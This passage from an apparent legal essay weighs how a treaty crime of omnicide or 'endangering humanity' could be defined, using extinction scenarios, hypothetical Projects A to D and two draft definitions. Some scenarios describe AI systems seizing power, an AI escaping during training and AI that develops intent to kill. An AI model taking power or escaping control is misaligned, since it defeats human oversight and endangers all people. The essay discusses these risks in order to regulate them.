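| Nobody | Machines take over the economy, farming stops paying and people starve | No | Possibly, late in the process |
| States | Automated drone forces retaliate against each other until a global war kills almost everyone | No, leaders intend to fight an enemy | Yes, those who set the rules for retaliation |
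| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after vaccinating its staff | Arguably | Yes |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds and carry it out | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems | AI systems take power and later use people as raw material | No | Possibly, those who released the systems |

Only the terrorists clearly intend to kill nearly everyone. It is less clear whether the company's leaders do, because they hope to bargain with the vaccine and might have preferred governments to give in before most people died. In the other three stories, nobody could be convicted of a crime that required an intention to end humanity.

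Critch and Tsimerman classify the drone war as intentional because the states intend to kill some people. They compare this to the rule in homicide law that intent to kill one victim can carry over to others. Their classification is reasonable for sorting scenarios, but a court applying Torres's definition should not treat intent to destroy an enemy's army as intent to destroy humanity.

A recklessness standard would cover more defendants, but not in every story. A president who orders drones to retaliate automatically, after generals have warned that the system could escalate without limit, has knowingly taken a risk. In the story about farming, thousands of officials and investors each make a small decision, and machines make many of the later ones. The last officials who could have kept farmland in use might be reckless, but by then they may have little power. In the story about AI systems,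 a frightened employee accepts a bribe and copies the software that makes the takeover possible. The employee is partly to blame, but is hardly the kind of defendant that a court for the gravest crimes is meant to try.

The table shows that a criminal law against omnicide could not replace a state's duty to regulate, because regulators can stop a dangerous process without finding anyone guilty. The taxonomy gives no probabilities, so the table is not evidence that three-fifths of the danger comes from events nobody intends.

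Project A falls into the category of individuals. No human in Projects B and D aims to cause the deaths, so these projects count as unintentional unless the AI system develops an intent to kill. Critch and Tsimerman expressly exclude extinction through falling births, so Project C is not covered.

### What a drafter has to decide

The most important choice is between intention and recklessness. An intention requirement is easier to defend for a crime that could bring life imprisonment, and it protects people who misjudge a danger. But it excludes the leaders who see a 50 or 10 per cent chance of disaster, and they may be more typical of real developers than a leader who is certain of it. Killean mentions a compromise, with separate grades of offence for intentional, reckless and negligent conduct, and lower sentences for the less serious grades.

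Intention can also be conditional, as with Kahn's doomsday machine. A government that installed it would hope never to set it off, but would have resolved to kill everyone if an enemy attacked. A drafter who wants the crime to cover that government should state that conditional intention counts, because the government's lawyers would argue that it intended only to deter. They would find it harder to deny that the machine created a risk.

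A recklessness standard needs a threshold of risk, and ordinary words are poorly suited to setting one for human extinction. "Substantial likelihood", the phrase in the ecocide definition, might not cover a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, even though that amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The writer Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton told her he would have stopped before the first atomic test if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million. With today's population, even that chance amounts to 24,000 expected deaths.

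With a fixed number, people would know clearly what the law forbids, as the principle of legality requires. But nobody can measure the risk from a new AI system to within one percentage point, let alone three in a million. A better rule would probably require an independent assessment before a project starts and make it a crime to go ahead without one or to hide evidence from the assessors.

Death is the clearest harm to prohibit. A crime of "ending the human species" would cover Project C, but it might also cover a writer who persuades people to have no children. McKinnon's definition does not mention killing, so paying everyone to remain childless could literally be conduct "fit to bring about" near extinction. Her aim is to protect people from wrongfully created dangers, which gives a court some reason to exclude free choices, but a drafter should put that limit in the definition itself.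 Losing control of governments to AI systems is also a serious harm, but people who have lost political power are still alive, and a separate law can cover that harm.

The crime should apply to private individuals acting alone, because requiring a state or organizational policy would exclude a biologist who acts alone. It should also apply to companies. Killean worries that if only individuals are tried, a corporation can present itself as respectable once a few managers have gone to prison. The ICC cannot try companies, so a convention would have to leave their prosecution to national courts.

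The law must also apply early. For a virus, it could apply from the point when someone makes or acquires the virus, and for an AI system that might escape during training, from the start of the training run.

The ICC would usually act too late. A convention could instead oblige states to prosecute suspects or extradite them, as the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking does. This would rely on national courts, which can act within days. The ICC could be a fallback if both the suspect's own state and the state holding the suspect refused to act.

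### Objections to any such crime

The threat of prison would do little to deter Project A's members, who are ready to die, but it may deter their suppliers and donors. It could also deter Project B's leaders. Even if they doubt that anyone will be alive in ten years, they want money and scientific recognition until then, and being arrested on the day training starts could deprive them of both.

Another complaint is that the law would be purely symbolic. This is largely true for Project A in a country with working police, because ordinary conspiracy charges already apply. Killean sees expressive value in naming ecocide among the worst crimes, and the same could hold for omnicide. Lemkin's word "genocide" helped people recognize a kind of wrong that "mass murder" described only vaguely. But a name alone would be a modest result for twenty years of negotiation. A convention would achieve more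 if it required states to investigate and extradite suspects and covered reckless leaders whom existing law does not reach.

The danger to legitimate research is more serious. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help countries prepare for a pandemic, and critics feared an accident. The virus was very unlikely to kill nearly everyone, so a careful court would acquit the researchers, but the possibility of a trial could still stop similar work. Researchers who give an AI system dangerous abilities to test safeguards could face the same problem.

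A recklessness offence could also punish people for being candid about risk. If the law made it criminal to build a system while knowing that it might cause extinction, the 2023 statement by the heads of leading AI companies would become evidence for the prosecution, and other executives would have a reason to stay silent. Drafters can reduce this problem by punishing leaders who deliberately avoid learning about the risk, and by protecting those who disclose their forecasts to an independent authority and follow its decision. The law would still have some chilling effect, but it is meant to stop a training run when the authority refuses approval because the risk is too high.

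Finally, the law would depend on states that might not join, especially the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers. They might well accept a treaty against intentional omnicide, since both have joined the Biological Weapons Convention and neither has anything to gain from protecting Project A. They would be much more likely to refuse an endangerment offence, because it would restrict their own companies and perhaps their armed forces. The treaty against intentional omnicide would therefore be the easiest for governments to accept, but it would also change the least. Other states could still apply the stricter version to executives who travel and to suppliers on their territory.

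### Two draft definitions

A narrow definition, close to Torres's idea, might read:

> **Omnicide.** A person commits omnicide if, intending to kill all or nearly all human beings, they do so or take a substantial step towards doing so. Their motive and whether they act alone are irrelevant.

A broader one, closer to McKinnon's, might read:

> A person in charge of a project commits the crime of **endangering humanity** if they start or continue it knowing that it creates a real and unjustified risk of killing all or nearly all human beings. The crime does not require anyone to be harmed. They have a defence if an authority independent of the project approved it after full disclosure of the risk.

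Project A's members commit omnicide once they take a substantial step, such as producing the virus. The prosecutor does not have to prove that they targeted a protected group, acted on an organization's policy or killed anyone. Endangering humanity is a less reliable charge because it requires a real risk. If the virus could never have infected anybody, the leaders are still guilty of omnicide but not of endangerment.

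In Project B, whether each leader commits omnicide under the narrow definition depends on what that leader expected. Under the ICC's standard of virtual certainty, the leader who forecast a 99 per cent risk probably commits omnicide by launching the system, and the leaders who forecast 50 and 10 per cent do not. All three could be guilty of endangering humanity, since their written forecasts show that they knew of the risk and they sought no independent approval. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the risk was real even though the system had harmed nobody, and experts could argue about this at length.

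Project C is not a crime under either definition, because it kills no one. If the movement's AI systems ran the food supply and its leaders knew the systems were likely to fail and starve the remaining population, the leaders could be guilty of endangering humanity.

The ministers in Project D are in the same position as the company's leaders, and the vote gives them no defence. Approval from a regulator that answers to those ministers would not protect them either, because the regulator is not independent of the project. The offence applies to people "in charge of a project". If it applied to anyone who "approved" the risk, its wording would cover the millions of citizens who voted yes.
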